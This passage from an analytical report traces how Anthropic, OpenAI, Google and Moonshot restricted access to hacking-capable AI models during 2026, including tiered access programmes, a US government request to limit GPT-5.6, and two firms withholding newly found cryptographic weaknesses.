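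| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it at first | Who set the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations | Anthropic |
| Mid-April | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams | OpenAI |
| 7 May | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Vetted defenders of critical infrastructure | OpenAI |
| 9 June | Claude Mythos 5 | Glasswing partners | Anthropic, working with the US government |
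| 26 June | GPT-5.6 | About 20 partners | OpenAI, at the US government's request |
| 21 July | Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | Governments and trusted partners | Google |

OpenAI was much less restrictive than Anthropic that spring. The Deep View's *OpenAI expands Mythos rival to wider audience* reports that OpenAI opened GPT-5.4-Cyber to thousands of people, one week after Anthropic had chosen about 50 organisations to get access to Mythos Preview. Later in April, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the general public with its standard safeguards.

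In May OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) set out three levels of access. Ordinary users got GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders got the same model with fewer refusals, for work such as checking code and analysing malicious software. A smaller group got GPT-5.5-Cyber, which would also help with authorised attacks on a client's own systems. OpenAI intended the first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber to refuse fewer requests than GPT-5.5, but not to be much more capable. It was restricting some uses of a model that it already sold to everyone, whereas Anthropic had withheld the whole model.

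Anthropic moved towards the same arrangement in June, when it sold Fable 5 to the public and kept the less guarded version for vetted users. In October it expanded its verification programme for security professionals, which also has three levels of access, and moved the Glasswing partners into it. Anthropic had first mentioned such a programme in April, so neither company simply copied the other. Both companies had to let security professionals do things that the companies wanted to forbid for everyone else.

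OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber on 22 June, while Anthropic's models were offline. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reported that it scored 85.6% on the CyberGym test, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5. Epoch AI suspected that leading models were already near the highest achievable score on this test, so the difference may mean little. Axios could not find out why the government had let OpenAI proceed while restricting Anthropic.

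Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners approved by the government. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Quartz (2026) reported that 20 partners would get access, and that Sam Altman told staff the government was approving access "customer by customer". Reuters reported that OpenAI said on 26 June that it was delaying the full public launch.

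This restricted release was the closest OpenAI came to what Anthropic had done in April, and the government initiated it. OpenAI said publicly that it did not want such a process to become the "long-term default" and that it expected to widen access within weeks. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its compliance as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation. But OpenAI had good reason to agree, because the government had forced a competitor's newest models offline two weeks earlier.

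Google restricted a more specialised product, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber. Google DeepMind (2026) described it as a significant improvement on the ordinary 3.5 Flash model and reported that it had found serious flaws in Google's own systems in two hours. The company planned to offer it only to governments and trusted partners, through its security program CodeMender. Google cited the "dual-use nature" of the technology as the reason (quoted in Paganini, 2026, *Google Released Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber AI*). Other CodeMender customers could use Google's generally available models.

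TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) pointed out that Google had published neither its criteria for choosing partners nor a date for general release. Help Net Security's *Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber becomes a vulnerability hunter* (2026) mentioned plans for broader access over time. Google had seen Anthropic's approach as a Glasswing partner, but it did not credit Anthropic when it explained its own decision.

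By late July, all three companies were limiting access to their most permissive or specialised hacking models. That is much more agreement than OpenAI achieved in 2019, but there is little evidence that Anthropic's example caused it. OpenAI already had its own programme, the government was pressing for limits, and each company could see the same danger in its own tests. Unlike Anthropic, neither rival withheld a general-purpose model from the public on its own initiative.

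### Kimi K3.1 Pro

These limits do not apply to developers that publish their models' weights. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that downloadable models trailed the best closed ones by six to seven months at hacking. If that lag held, anyone could download a model that hacked as well as Mythos Preview by about October or November, and the classifiers on Anthropic's servers could not block its answers.

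Moonshot, a Chinese developer, tried a different precaution with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched that October. The company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. This probably limits a model's hacking ability without eliminating it, because general improvements in programming and reasoning also make a model better at hacking. Mythos Preview, for example, could hack even though Anthropic had not specifically trained it to.

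Moonshot published the weights 12 days after the launch. Anyone with them can train the model further on the kind of material Moonshot removed. That takes data, skill and computing power, so the filtering may hinder amateurs, but a well-funded group could probably reverse some of its effect.

### Two rivals withhold a method

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had made the discoveries separately while testing unreleased models. They told the US government first, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. Both said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. They also moved up their own adoption of those standards to the first half of 2027.

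OpenAI withheld GPT-2's weights but published the method, which others used to rebuild the model within months. In 2026 the companies also withheld the knowledge behind their models, so independent researchers could not examine the evidence.

Secrecy gives the users of the affected algorithms time to replace them, but probably not much. Two companies found weaknesses independently, so a third might too, and it would have no obligation to keep them secret. Replacing cryptography across the internet takes far longer than repairing a single program, because every organisation that uses the old algorithms has to change its systems.
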